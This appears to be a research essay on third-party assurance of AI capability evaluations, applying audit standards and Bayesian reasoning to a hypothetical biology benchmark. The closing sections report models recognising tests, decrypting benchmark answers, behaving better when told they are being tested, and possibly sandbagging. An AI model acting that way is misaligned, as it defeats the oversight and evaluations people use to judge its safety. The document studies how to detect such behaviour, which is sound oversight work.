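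Reducing the risk from 30% to 5% takes about two and a half times as many transcripts, whatever the error rate. For the error that would reverse the result, this adds only nine transcripts, perhaps a day or two of an expert's time. The difference in sample size alone is therefore little reason to settle for limited assurance. Most of the extra work for reasonable assurance is probably in testing the developer's controls and establishing that the logs are complete.

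The formula also does not determine how many runs the developer should make. Brown lists how many model runs make a sufficient sample as one of the unsettled questions. In the example, 1,000 runs look like enough, because 31% is much further from 50% than the margin of error. The usual 95% margin would be about 3 percentage points either way if every run were independent, and about 6 points if the five runs of a task always had the same outcome, since the test would then in effect have only 200 results.

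### What no number of transcripts can show

A misgraded run is an error of execution, meaning the developer did not carry out its own test properly. Such errors usually leave evidence in the records. For example, if a run was marked as a fail but deserved a pass, a biologist can see this by reading the model's answer in the transcript.

The remaining transcripts don't show whether a run was discarded. Auditors have the same problem with unrecorded sales or debts. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and must sample from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor might start from shipping documents. A reviewer of the biology test might start from the bills for computing time or the launch system's records, and check that each run has a transcript.

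Inadequate elicitation is a different problem because the missing evidence never existed. Better prompts or tools might have raised the score to 55%, but nobody made those runs. A reviewer who read all 1,000 transcripts could be certain of what the model did with the developer's prompts, tools and time limits, and still not know what it could have done with better ones. ISAE 3000 includes a general warning that more evidence may not make up for poor quality, but here even excellent evidence would cover only the runs that were made.

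The effect can be large. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times. In cybersecurity tests published in March 2026, AISI varied how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) the model could use per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI has since found that fixed limits can also understate ability in areas such as software engineering and mathematics. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* explains that if performance is still rising when the model reaches the token limit, the score is only a minimum estimate of its ability.

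These results do not show that the biology score is too low. If 8% of the 200 tasks went from never solved to always solved, the score would rise by eight points to 39%, still below the threshold. But AISI's 8% comes from cybersecurity, and the reviewer cannot work out the equivalent figure for biology from transcripts of runs with a lower limit.

The transcripts may contain hints, such as many runs that stopped at the token limit or a search tool that kept failing. The reviewer can also compare the developer's effort with what an attacker could manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's policy 75% on this point. The policy tied elicitation to the resources of the attackers the developer was worried about, and named techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on the task). The evaluators still wanted to know what resources the developer assumed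 those attackers had and how much compute the developer used for fine-tuning.

To learn more, someone has to make new runs. The developer could repeat the test with several token limits and show the reviewer whether the score levels off, or the reviewer could hire an elicitation specialist to try to beat 31%. A score of 55% would show that 31% understated what the model can do. If the specialist failed to beat 31%, the reviewer would know only that the methods tried did not work in the time available. That is useful evidence, but there is no formula for how many methods are enough, because nobody has a list of all possible methods to sample from at random.

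### What a clean finding is worth

The reader of a limited assurance report learns that nothing has come to the reviewer's attention. How much should this change the reader's mind? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. If *p* is the chance that the claim was materially wrong before the review, and *d* is the chance that the reviewer would have caught the error, then:

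> chance that the claim is wrong after a clean finding = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This version assumes that there are no false alarms, so that a reviewer always clears a correct claim.

Suppose 20 of 100 claims like the one about the biology test are materially wrong, and three reviewers each examine all 100. The first is thorough and catches 95% of the wrong claims. The second catches 60%. The third does little more than ask the developer some questions and catches 10%.

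| Chance of catching an error | Wrong claims cleared | All claims cleared | Chance that a cleared claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 8 | 88 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 18.4% |

All three reviewers can truthfully write, for every claim they clear, that nothing has come to their attention. The reader can be fairly confident in a claim after the thorough review, but the weakest review lowers the chance of a material error only from 20% to 18.4%. That is hard to describe as "clearly more than inconsequential", the minimum for limited assurance. The reader has to work out from the summary of the work which kind of review it was.

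The chance that a claim is wrong despite a clean finding also depends on how often the developer's claims were wrong before the review. If only 5% were wrong, a clean finding from even the weakest reviewer would leave a 4.5% chance of error. If half were wrong, a clean finding from the thorough reviewer would leave a 4.8% chance. The two results are about equally reassuring, but in the first case nearly all the reassurance comes from the developer's record.

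Weak elicitation can undo much of the benefit of a careful review. Suppose each developer claims its model's ability, not just its score, is below the threshold. Of the 20 wrong claims, 5 come from misgrading and 15 from weak elicitation. A reviewer who reads every transcript and catches all 5 grading errors will still clear 95 claims, of which 15 are wrong. The chance that a cleared claim is wrong therefore falls only from 20% to 15.8%.

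#### Why the audit risk model gives a different number

For the same three reviewers, the audit risk model gives 1%, 8% and 18%, slightly less than Bayes' rule, because the model divides the missed errors by all 100 claims. Someone reading a cleared claim needs to know what share of the cleared claims is wrong, which is what Bayes' rule gives.

The gap is small here but grows when errors are common. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, worked through a case with a 75% chance of a material error, in which the controls would miss the error 30% of the time, the analysis 40% and the detailed tests 25%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 2.25%, but the Bayesian version that Leslie favoured gives 8.3%. In Leslie's extreme case, where the auditor knows that there is a material error, multiplication gives 3%, although the chance that the accounts are wrong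 is 100%.

Leslie argued that an auditor who gives a clean opinion should be satisfied that the accounts are probably right, given everything the auditor has found. Kinney, in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, agreed with most of the paper but had reservations. By the early 1990s, according to Woodhead's *Audit Risk Modelling* (1992), the established approach was multiplication in the United States and the United Kingdom and the Bayesian model in Canada. Most auditors who use statistics still don't use Bayes' rule, according to *Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*.

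Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, added that interpreting a test result requires knowing how often the test rejects a correct claim. Suppose the weakest reviewer also objects to 10% of correct claims, the same rate as for wrong ones. They clear 18 of the 20 wrong claims and 72 of the 80 correct ones, so 20% of the cleared claims are wrong, the same share as before the review. In practice, a reviewer should raise few false alarms, because the standard requires them to investigate a suspected problem before changing the conclusion.

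### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations above assume independent errors, honest records and a random sample. A real review of an AI evaluation may have none of these.

Errors in AI evaluations tend to come in groups. If the reference answer for a task is wrong, the grader will probably misgrade all five runs of that task. This does no harm if the reviewer draws transcripts at random from all 1,000. But because understanding a task takes time, a reviewer may prefer to pick 12 tasks and read all five runs of each. Sixty transcripts drawn at random would be enough to rule out a 5% error rate at 5% risk, but these 60 cover only 12 tasks. If the errors affect 10 whole tasks out of 200, the reviewer has a 54% chance of missing them all.

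The reviewer's mistakes may also be linked to the developer's. The audit risk model multiplies control risk by detection risk, which assumes the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error because the developer missed it. If the reviewer learns what counts as a correct answer from the developer's own grading guide, both will miss any error in the guide. A reviewer who expected an overall risk of 1% (40% × 50% × 5%) would then face a 20% risk (40% × 50% × 100%) for that kind of error. An independent biologist would help if they first worked out the answers without the guide, but they might still overlook some errors. If they recognised only half of the misgraded runs they read, the reviewer would need 119 transcripts instead of 59.

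The logs come from the company whose claim is under review. According to ISAE 3000, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, and internal evidence is more reliable when the controls over it work. If a developer edited the transcripts to turn successes into failures, the reviewer could read all of them and find nothing wrong. To reduce this risk, the reviewer has to obtain records that the test team could not change, or watch some of the runs.

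Finally, the sample may not be random. The PCAOB requires that every item have a chance of selection, but a developer may choose the transcripts itself or hold back those it considers too hazardous to show even a reviewer. In a biology test, the most hazardous transcripts are likely to be those with the best answers, so they are also where passes wrongly marked as failures would be found. When an auditor cannot examine some sampled items, the PCAOB advises asking whether the conclusion would change if all of them were wrong. A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to the whole biology test. If the developer held back 200 failed runs and all of them were really passes, the score would be 51%, so the reviewer could not ignore them. If it held back only 100, the score could be at most 41%, and the reviewer could still conclude that it was below the threshold, provided the other 900 runs were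 graded correctly.

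## What withholding the method does to an attestation

A developer can withhold its method from the public alone, or withhold parts of it from the reviewer as well. Only the second has to lower the level of assurance, because it leaves the reviewer with less evidence. Auditors, for example, give reasonable assurance on a company's accounts even though readers of the accounts never see the invoices and bank statements behind them.

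But those readers can look up the accounting rules, which are the criteria. In the biology test, the developer also withholds the grading rules, so readers do not know what the 31% measures. The effect of secrecy therefore depends on what the developer withholds and from whom.

| Withheld part | If only the public cannot see it | If the reviewer cannot see it either |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the 1,000 runs | No effect, as with a company's invoices | The reviewer cannot check the marks |
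| The 200 tasks | Little effect, if readers know what the tasks cover and how the developer chose them | The reviewer cannot tell whether the tasks match their description |
| Prompts and tools | Readers need at least a description to interpret the score | The reviewer cannot judge the elicitation |
| Grading rules | Readers lack the criteria, which may rule out a public attestation | The reviewer cannot judge the criteria and should not accept the work |

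Even when the work is confidential, ISAE 3000 requires the reviewer to keep a file that would let an experienced practitioner with no connection to the work understand what the reviewer did and found. Firms ordinarily keep such files for at least five years. The file can identify by number the transcripts the reviewer read, without copying hazardous text, so a second reviewer with access to the developer's records could retrace the work.

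### Conditions for accepting the work

Paragraph 24 of ISAE 3000 lists the conditions that a reviewer must check before accepting an engagement. It requires suitable roles for the parties, a subject that people can measure consistently, suitable and available criteria, access to evidence, a written report and a rational purpose. The IAASB added the five characteristics of suitable criteria to this list after commenters on the draft asked for more emphasis on them.

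To find out whether the evidence will be available, the reviewer can ask the developer to agree in advance to provide access to all relevant information it knows of, any further information the reviewer requests, and unrestricted access to the staff. If the developer refuses, the reviewer knows early that the evidence may not be available.

The rational purpose condition is vague, but the guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text fits AI developers well. The reviewer should consider who chose the criteria and how much room they leave for bias, whether the client has excluded anything and why, and whether the client wants to attach the reviewer's name to the claim inappropriately. When an engagement covers only part of a subject, the reviewer may also ask whether the client is leaving out less favourable results. If the developer ran five biology tests and wants an attestation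 only on the one with the lowest score, the reviewer has a good reason to decline.

If a condition is missing and the developer will not fix it, but a law still requires the reviewer to do the work, the report must not cite ISAE 3000.

### Can a reviewer attest publicly against secret criteria?

On a strict reading of paragraph 24, the reviewer in the biology example cannot give the public any assurance on the 31%, because the grading rules are criteria and the public, who are intended users, cannot see them. The fact that the reviewer has seen everything does not change this. Limited assurance would not help either, because the same condition applies to both limited and reasonable assurance.

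A reader who does not know the rule for passing a task could misunderstand even a flawless attestation. Suppose each task asks for a ten-step laboratory procedure. If an answer passes with five correct steps, a model that scores 31% is fairly weak. If an answer passes only with all ten correct, the same score could be alarming, because the model may have got nine steps right in many of the failed runs.

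The strict argument is sound for the example as it stands, but the developer can do something about it. Users need the criteria in order to understand how the developer measured performance, and that takes much less information than repeating the test. The developer could publish a general rule:

> A run succeeds if the answer contains every step that the reference answer marks as essential and no mistake that would ruin the experiment. A refusal counts as a failure. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of runs.

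Nobody could make a pathogen with the published rule. The reference answers, which list the actual steps, can stay secret, and the reviewer can check confidentially that they fit the rule. McCaslin and colleagues give a similar example, an instruction for an automatic grader to award a point for each step that matches a "gold standard" answer. The instruction reveals nothing about the answer. They also show how a developer might publish a sample task with the pathogen and protocol blacked out, and state that its difficulty is about average for the test.

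The tasks are arguably criteria too, because a different set of 200 tasks would produce a different score. The published criteria should therefore cover how the developer chose the tasks, for instance which stages of laboratory work they come from and in what proportions. Listing the tasks themselves would add detail that most readers could not use.

A developer may publish only a summary of its rules if the summary includes every choice that could change a reader's decision. ISAE 3000 rules out loose descriptions such as "in substantial compliance with" a set of criteria, and "graded to expert standards" would have the same fault. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an American attestation standard, competent people who apply the same criteria should ordinarily get similar results. The reviewer could test the summary by giving it, along with some answers and the reference answers, to two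 biologists who have never seen the full rules. If their marks differ widely from the developer's, the summary probably leaves out something important.

Even a general rule may be too sensitive to publish. The reviewer can then attest to a narrower claim for which readers do have the criteria, such as that 310 of the 1,000 recorded runs are marked as successes. The reviewer may need to state in the report that it does not cover the rest of the evaluation, because readers could otherwise mistake a check of the arithmetic for a check of the test. The other option is to write the report for a smaller group of readers who can see the rules.

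### Reports restricted to named readers

A restricted-use report names the people who may rely on it. The reviewer might restrict the report to the national regulator and the developer's supervisory board. Both could read the full grading rules, ask questions and confirm that the rules suit their purposes. Under ISAE 3000, a supervisory board can be an intended user even though it is part of the developer.

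Under the American standard, *AT Section 101*, the reviewer must restrict the report if only specified parties can see the criteria. Under the international standard, ISAE 3000, the reviewer must warn readers that the claim may not be suitable for other purposes, but restricting the report is optional.

Suppose the regulator receives a clean restricted report, and the developer then announces that "an independent reviewer found no problems with our biology test". The announcement gives the public no assurance as the standards define it, because the public lacks the criteria, but most readers will not know that the report was restricted. The PCAOB advises reviewers to consider telling clients that restricted reports are not for wider distribution, but does not make reviewers responsible for what clients do with them.

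A restriction on who may use a report still applies after the report is published. If the developer publishes a restricted report alongside one for general use, each keeps its status, but if the reviewer combines the two in a single report, the restriction applies to all of it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3305*, on special reports by auditors, a restriction paragraph is appropriate even for some reports to regulators that may by law become public records.

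Because a restriction does little to stop people from quoting the report, the reviewer needs to address this before accepting the work. The likelihood of wider distribution is one factor the reviewer considers under the rational-purpose condition. The contract could forbid the developer from mentioning the review in public, or require any mention to include the restriction. A restricted report also cannot properly support a public badge, since the full report has to be readily available wherever a reviewer's symbol appears.

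### When the reviewer cannot get the evidence

Withholding information from the reviewer creates a scope limitation if it leaves the reviewer without enough evidence. In the earlier case, a developer holds back transcripts of failed runs. If the reviewer finds no errors in the remaining transcripts, the likely conclusion depends on how many are missing.

| Failed runs held back | Highest possible score | Likely conclusion |
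|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.5% | Clean, because the gap could not change a decision |
| 100 | 41% | Qualified, because the score could be well above 31%, though still below 50% |
| 200 | 51% | Disclaimer, because the model might have reached the threshold |
| All 690 | 100% | Disclaimer or withdrawal |

The entries in this table are judgements, and another reviewer might qualify the conclusion where the table has a disclaimer. Before doing either, the reviewer should look for another way to get the evidence. For example, a biologist with a security clearance might be able to read the withheld transcripts on the reviewer's behalf. The reviewer would have to assess the biologist's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the field to evaluate the work, and take sole responsibility for the conclusion.

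The reason evidence is missing also matters. A developer's refusal to hand over 100 transcripts leaves the same gap as a disk failure that destroyed them, but it also gives the reviewer reason to wonder what they contain. Under ISAE 3000, a refusal may affect the reviewer's view of the risk and the decision to continue. The PCAOB goes further for examinations, the American equivalent of reasonable assurance. If the client significantly limits the work, the reviewer should generally disclaim an opinion or withdraw. In an American review, which gives limited assurance, a reviewer who cannot complete the necessary procedures should withdraw.

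Withdrawal protects the reviewer better than it protects the public. If the engagement was never made public, outsiders won't learn that it ended, and the developer can look for a less demanding reviewer. A published disclaimer at least shows that a reviewer tried and could not reach a conclusion. In the public sector, some laws require the reviewer to report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if someone tries to limit the work. For engagements with AI developers, an announcement at the start would partly serve the same purpose, because people would notice if no report appeared.

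Missing evidence does not excuse a reviewer from reporting a known problem. If the developer withholds 100 transcripts and the reviewer also discovers a hidden batch of high-scoring runs, the report must describe both.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a template for reporting on AI systems, the *AI Assurance Report*, which borrows from business accounting. The template has four ratings, and the lowest (1) is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The reviewer rates each stage of a system's life separately, so a developer that withheld its test logs could get this rating for testing and a higher one for data collection. The template usefully makes lack of access visible, but it puts it on the same scale as poor compliance, so a reader may think a system with a 1 is worse than one with a 2. A disclaimer avoids this because it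 expresses no view of the system.

### Why the reviewer cannot drop to limited assurance

The rule against changing to limited assurance when evidence runs short can seem harsh. Suppose a reviewer has agreed to give reasonable assurance and plans to read 59 transcripts, but the developer cuts off access after 24, all correctly graded. A reviewer who had planned to read just 24 for limited assurance could now sign.

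If a reviewer plans to read 24 of 1,000 transcripts, chooses them at random and reads them all, the sampling formula applies. If the developer can end access at any moment, 24 clean transcripts are weaker evidence about the other 976 than the formula implies, because the developer can wait to end access until the reviewer gets close to something awkward. It would also make little sense for the reviewer to write that nothing has come to their attention when the developer's refusal has.

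Even when the assurance level changes for an acceptable reason, the reviewer must not disregard evidence from before the change. If the reviewer had already found several misgraded answers, those errors would still count. If the developer imposes a new restriction after the reviewer has accepted a limited assurance engagement, withdrawal may be appropriate too.

### How far the reviewer can rely on the developer's word

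Some facts about a withheld method are hard to establish from records, for example that nobody at the company ran the test with better prompts and got 55%. For these, reviewers turn to the letter described earlier, in which the developer confirms that it has handed over all relevant information. Under ISAE 3000, the developer must also confirm that its claim reflects all relevant matters. The reviewer can request more, such as a statement that the developer has disclosed every significant weakness in its controls. The PCAOB suggests a statement that the developer has disclosed all known matters that contradict its claim, which would include a run that scored 55%.

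The developer's letter cannot replace other evidence. The reviewer still has a scope limitation if the letter is the only support for the claim that there were no other runs, or that the withheld transcripts are graded the same way as the others.

Senior managers ordinarily sign the letter, but the reviewer must consider whether they are likely to be well informed. A chief executive may sincerely confirm that no runs were discarded because the test team never mentioned any. The reviewer could ask the engineers who ran the test to sign as well. If a contractor ran the test before the developer hired the reviewer, the contractor may have no obligation to sign anything.

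The reviewer compares the developer's letter with the other evidence and dates it as close as possible to the final report. If the letter turns out to be unreliable, for example because it confirms 1,000 runs when the computing bills point to 1,400, the reviewer has to reconsider the integrity of the people who signed it and how far to trust everything else they said. If the developer refuses to sign a letter that the reviewer considers necessary, the PCAOB's rules do not allow a clean opinion in an examination.

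### Editing and veto rights

Developers have legitimate reasons to see a report before publication. They can correct factual mistakes and point out hazardous details. Brundage and colleagues note that audits of AI companies also allow them to fix problems before the results come out. If the reviewer finds that the true score is 41%, the developer can correct its claim and the reviewer can give a clean conclusion on the new figure. But the developer must not decide what the reviewer concludes about the claim.

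ISAE 3000 has no specific rule on vetoes, but it makes the reviewer solely responsible for the conclusion and sets minimum contents for the report. AT Section 101 requires the report to include all of the reviewer's significant reservations, so a reviewer who let the developer delete one would break that rule. Even when a law prescribes the report's wording, ISAE 3000 requires the reviewer to consider whether readers might misunderstand it. If extra explanation would not help, the reviewer must refuse the work unless a law compels them to accept it. A client should presumably have no more freedom over the wording than a legislature does.

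A veto over publication is different from a right to edit. In a voluntary engagement, the reviewer usually addresses the report to the client, and ISAE 3000 does not oblige the client to publish it. Anthropic, for instance, held a veto over METR's review of its risk report. The effect of each right is easiest to see in the earlier example, where 20 of 100 claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones.

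| The developer's rights | Reports that look clean | Chance that a claim with a clean report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 9.1% |
| Veto over publication, one reviewer | 88 | 9.1% |
| Veto over publication, up to three reviewers in turn | About 96 | 16.4% |
| Right to delete any objection | 100 | 20% |

If the developer can only veto publication, the clean reports are as reliable as before, but the public never sees the 12 unfavourable ones. If the developer can quietly try again with another reviewer, a wrong claim has a 78% chance of getting past at least one of three reviewers, assuming they miss errors independently. If the developer can delete objections, every claim gets a clean report, so a clean report provides no information about whether the claim is right.

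The table assumes that the reviewer works equally hard in every case. But a reviewer who knows that the developer will withhold a critical report, and perhaps hire someone else next year, may be tempted to write a milder one. A contract that forbids the developer to publish an edited version, and requires it to disclose any earlier reviews of the same claim, would remove much of that temptation. If the developer needs to cut hazardous passages, the reviewer can state whether the cuts affect the conclusion.

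When the developer includes the attestation in its model report, the reviewer has to read the rest of the report for material inconsistencies. If the developer writes elsewhere in the report that the reviewer has confirmed the model is safe, the reviewer can ask for a correction and, if necessary, withhold the attestation.

### Third-party statements under STREAM

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and a model report can earn full, half or no credit on each. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if an independent party vouches for them, as STREAM recommends, and the developer confirms in the model report that the party received them. The developer may do this for any criterion if it reasonably believes that publishing the details would be against the public interest.

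If a developer could fully demonstrate that its elicitation was rigorous only by disclosing sensitive details, it should include a third party's attestation of the rigour. For methods of getting around a model's safeguards, the developer need only have shared the details with at least one third party.

These provisions do not specify a level of assurance or how much work the third party must do. An "attestation relevant to this information" could mean that a government institute received a file, that the file matches the developer's description, or that the institute considers the elicitation rigorous. A clerk could confirm receipt, but judging rigour might take specialists weeks. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Readers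 learn little from this sharing unless those bodies publish what they checked and concluded.

STREAM also concerns only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can satisfy it if the developer describes the test fully, so an attestation that fills a gap in the description does not make the test good. STREAM helps a reviewer most by making developers write down their criteria. For full credit, a developer has to state whether it registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change its conclusion. If the developer in the biology example had registered its 50% threshold with a government institute before the first run, the institute could confirm the date and the number without revealing any of the tasks.

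## Which level each claim about an evaluation can bear

A developer that publishes "31%, below our danger threshold of 50%" wants readers to accept several claims, from how its staff ran the test to how safe the model is. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. A reviewer who gave all of them the same level of assurance would promise either too much about the model's safety or too little about the score.

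The table splits the published result into five claims and gives the highest level of assurance a reviewer can usually defend for each. These levels are for a reviewer with full access to the withheld material, the staff and the model.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Highest defensible level |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | We ran the test as we described it | Reasonable |
| Score | The 31% matches the logs | Reasonable |
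| Omissions | Nothing we withheld would change the conclusion | Usually limited |
| Ability | The tasks and elicitation were good enough to reveal what the model can do | Seldom more than limited, sometimes neither |
| Safety | The model is therefore safe to release | Neither |

Accountants already vary the level of assurance with the type of claim. For reports on companies' financial information, the Australian standard-setter AUASB permits limited or reasonable assurance on historical figures, but only limited assurance on the assumptions behind a forecast. The execution and score claims resemble historical figures because they concern past events that left records. The ability claim is closer to an assumption because it is partly about results under conditions that nobody has tried.

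### Did the developer run the test as described?

The criteria here are the developer's own description of the test, so the description has to be specific enough to check. A reviewer can neither confirm nor refute a claim like "we used strong elicitation". A usable description gives the model version, the number of tasks and attempts, the tools and token limit, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

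The reviewer can compare this description with the configuration files, the launch system's records and the computing bills. They can check that the model in the logs is the one the developer is releasing, and watch staff repeat a few tasks. For reasonable assurance, they would also have to test the controls that are supposed to record every run.

The claim would be false if the developer had discarded a batch of runs, or had changed the prompts halfway through while describing a single set. It would also be false if the developer had tested a version from three weeks before release and then trained the model further. In that case every log would be genuine, but the 31% would come from a version that nobody is going to use.

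A reviewer with full access can realistically give reasonable assurance after confirming that the test team could not delete or alter the records. A small developer that keeps its logs in a shared folder probably cannot support that level and should agree on limited assurance at the start.

Full access is still rare. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff will see a large number of transcripts and the models' raw written reasoning, but only selected evaluations, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access. A reviewer with this much material could check many scores but would find it harder to establish that no runs were missing.

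A conclusion on the execution claim could read:

> In our opinion, the developer ran the biology test, in all material respects, as its published description states. This opinion covers all runs of the test on the version of the model released on [date].

### Does the 31% match the logs?

This is the easiest claim to check, because the logs exist and a qualified person can repeat the grading. The criteria are the published scoring rule. The reviewer recounts all 1,000 marks and has an independent biologist regrade a random sample.

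Errors in the automatic grader or inconsistent treatment of unusual runs could make the claim false. Suppose a tool crashed in 100 of the 690 failed runs. The score is 31% if the scoring rule counts crashes as failures, and 34% (310 out of 900) if it excludes crashed runs. The reviewer can give reasonable assurance under either rule, provided the developer published the rule it used.

An accurate score can still measure the wrong thing. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the test's answers. A reviewer who compared the marks with the logs might find no discrepancy, because the model did give the right answers. If the scoring rule does not cover this kind of cheating, the reviewer can still give a positive opinion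 on the count. The reviewer should, however, draw attention to the problem and consider it when assessing the claim about the model's ability.

For the biology test, the conclusion could read:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that its model succeeded in 31% of the 1,000 runs is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the published scoring rule.

### Could the withheld material change the conclusion?

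Whether an omission matters depends on what readers would do if they knew about it. To turn this into a criterion, the developer could publish a rule that defines a material omission as any fact that would:

- put the score at or above 50%
- show that a "success" means something different from what the public description implies
- reveal a worse result on another test of the same ability

The rule itself contains nothing hazardous, so readers can see the standard without seeing the documents.

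The reviewer then reads the withheld material with this rule in mind. A second biology test with a score of 60% would defeat the claim. So might a memo in which one of the developer's biologists explains that the grading rules mark answers wrong that would work in a laboratory.

The level depends on how broadly the developer words the claim. Reasonable assurance is possible for "Nothing in these 40 withheld documents is material" because the reviewer can read all 40. "We have withheld nothing material" also covers emails, abandoned experiments and conversations, and no system records all of these. The reviewer can interview staff and ask for a signed letter, but would struggle to show that the list of withheld material was complete. Readers will usually want the broader claim, so reviewers will usually give limited assurance.

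Restrictions on the reviewer's report also affect this claim. Transluce has agreed to let OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and not to publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it can state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI declined. These disclosures are more useful to a reader than a bare statement that somebody examined confidential material.

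A limited assurance conclusion on omissions could read:

> We read everything on the developer's list of withheld documents and asked its staff about anything missing from the list. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer withheld a fact that is material under its published rule.

### Could the test reveal the model's ability?

The ability claim is true only if the tasks resemble the work a weapon-maker would have to do and the elicitation brings out most of what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, states that without details of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration.

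Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough, so the developer has to supply a criterion. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* could provide part of one. The developer could also specify the resources of potential attackers, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests. For the biology test, it might describe a small group with some laboratory training, three months to work, and $50,000 for computing. The reviewer would then judge the test against that group instead of an unlimited idea of "full ability". Without such a description, the criteria are unsuitable, and ISAE 3000 permits neither limited nor reasonable assurance.

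The reviewer can ask biologists whether the tasks cover the difficult stages of the real work, and hire a specialist to try to get a score above 31%. One well-documented set of runs scoring 50% or more, using only resources the attacker would have, would disprove the claim.

#### Elicitation gaps

Recent research gives a reviewer good reason to doubt that any one score is close to the best a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token limits substantially improved results in cybersecurity, mathematics and other areas, and that a fixed limit can understate newer models more than older ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that all of them kept producing better solutions as the limit rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gain from each tenfold increase eventually shrank.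 A tester could therefore not have called the elicitation complete at any limit in that range.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* therefore recommends reporting capability over a range of budgets, which would help a reviewer of the biology test. If each tenfold increase in tokens added 5 points to the 31%, the model would need about 6,300 times the original budget to reach 50%. At 10 points per increase, it would need only about 80 times. The reviewer could compare the cost of either budget with the attacker's $50,000. Limited assurance suits this kind of comparison because it assumes that the trend continues.

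A token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose with the time a human expert would take. If the failures in the biology test are concentrated in its longest tasks, the reviewer should ask for new runs with a higher limit.

A model that reaches its token limit might not have done better with a higher one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one model that reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. A much larger budget barely changed its success rate, apparently because the model was using its tokens unproductively. The reviewer therefore cannot infer an elicitation gap from the original runs and needs extra runs with a larger budget.

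#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also perform differently because it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest closed model in each family did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

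Models do not always write down that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in its study represented test prompts and real prompts differently in their internal activations. A reviewer could therefore read all 1,000 transcripts, find no mention of a test, and still not know whether the model had recognised one.

It is less clear how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the stated purpose was right and worsened them if it was wrong. On this evidence, safety tests may make models look more dangerous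 than they are.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found an effect in the other direction. In a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and its author calls it tentative, but it suggests that a reviewer cannot rely on results from last year's model.

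Developers do not yet publish enough to settle how test awareness affects evaluation results. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reported that test awareness shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 32–36% for earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

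Most of this research concerns conduct, such as cheating or ignoring a warning. In a test of ability like the biology one, the danger is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. To score 31%, a model that could pass 500 of the 1,000 runs would have to fail 190 of those 500 (38%) deliberately. None of these studies shows a model doing this on a biology test, but a plausible wrong answer looks much the same in a transcript whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

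The reviewer can look for sandbagging by removing the signs of a test from some tasks and running them again. Access to the model's internals allows a more direct check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The reviewer must be clear about what such a check covers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

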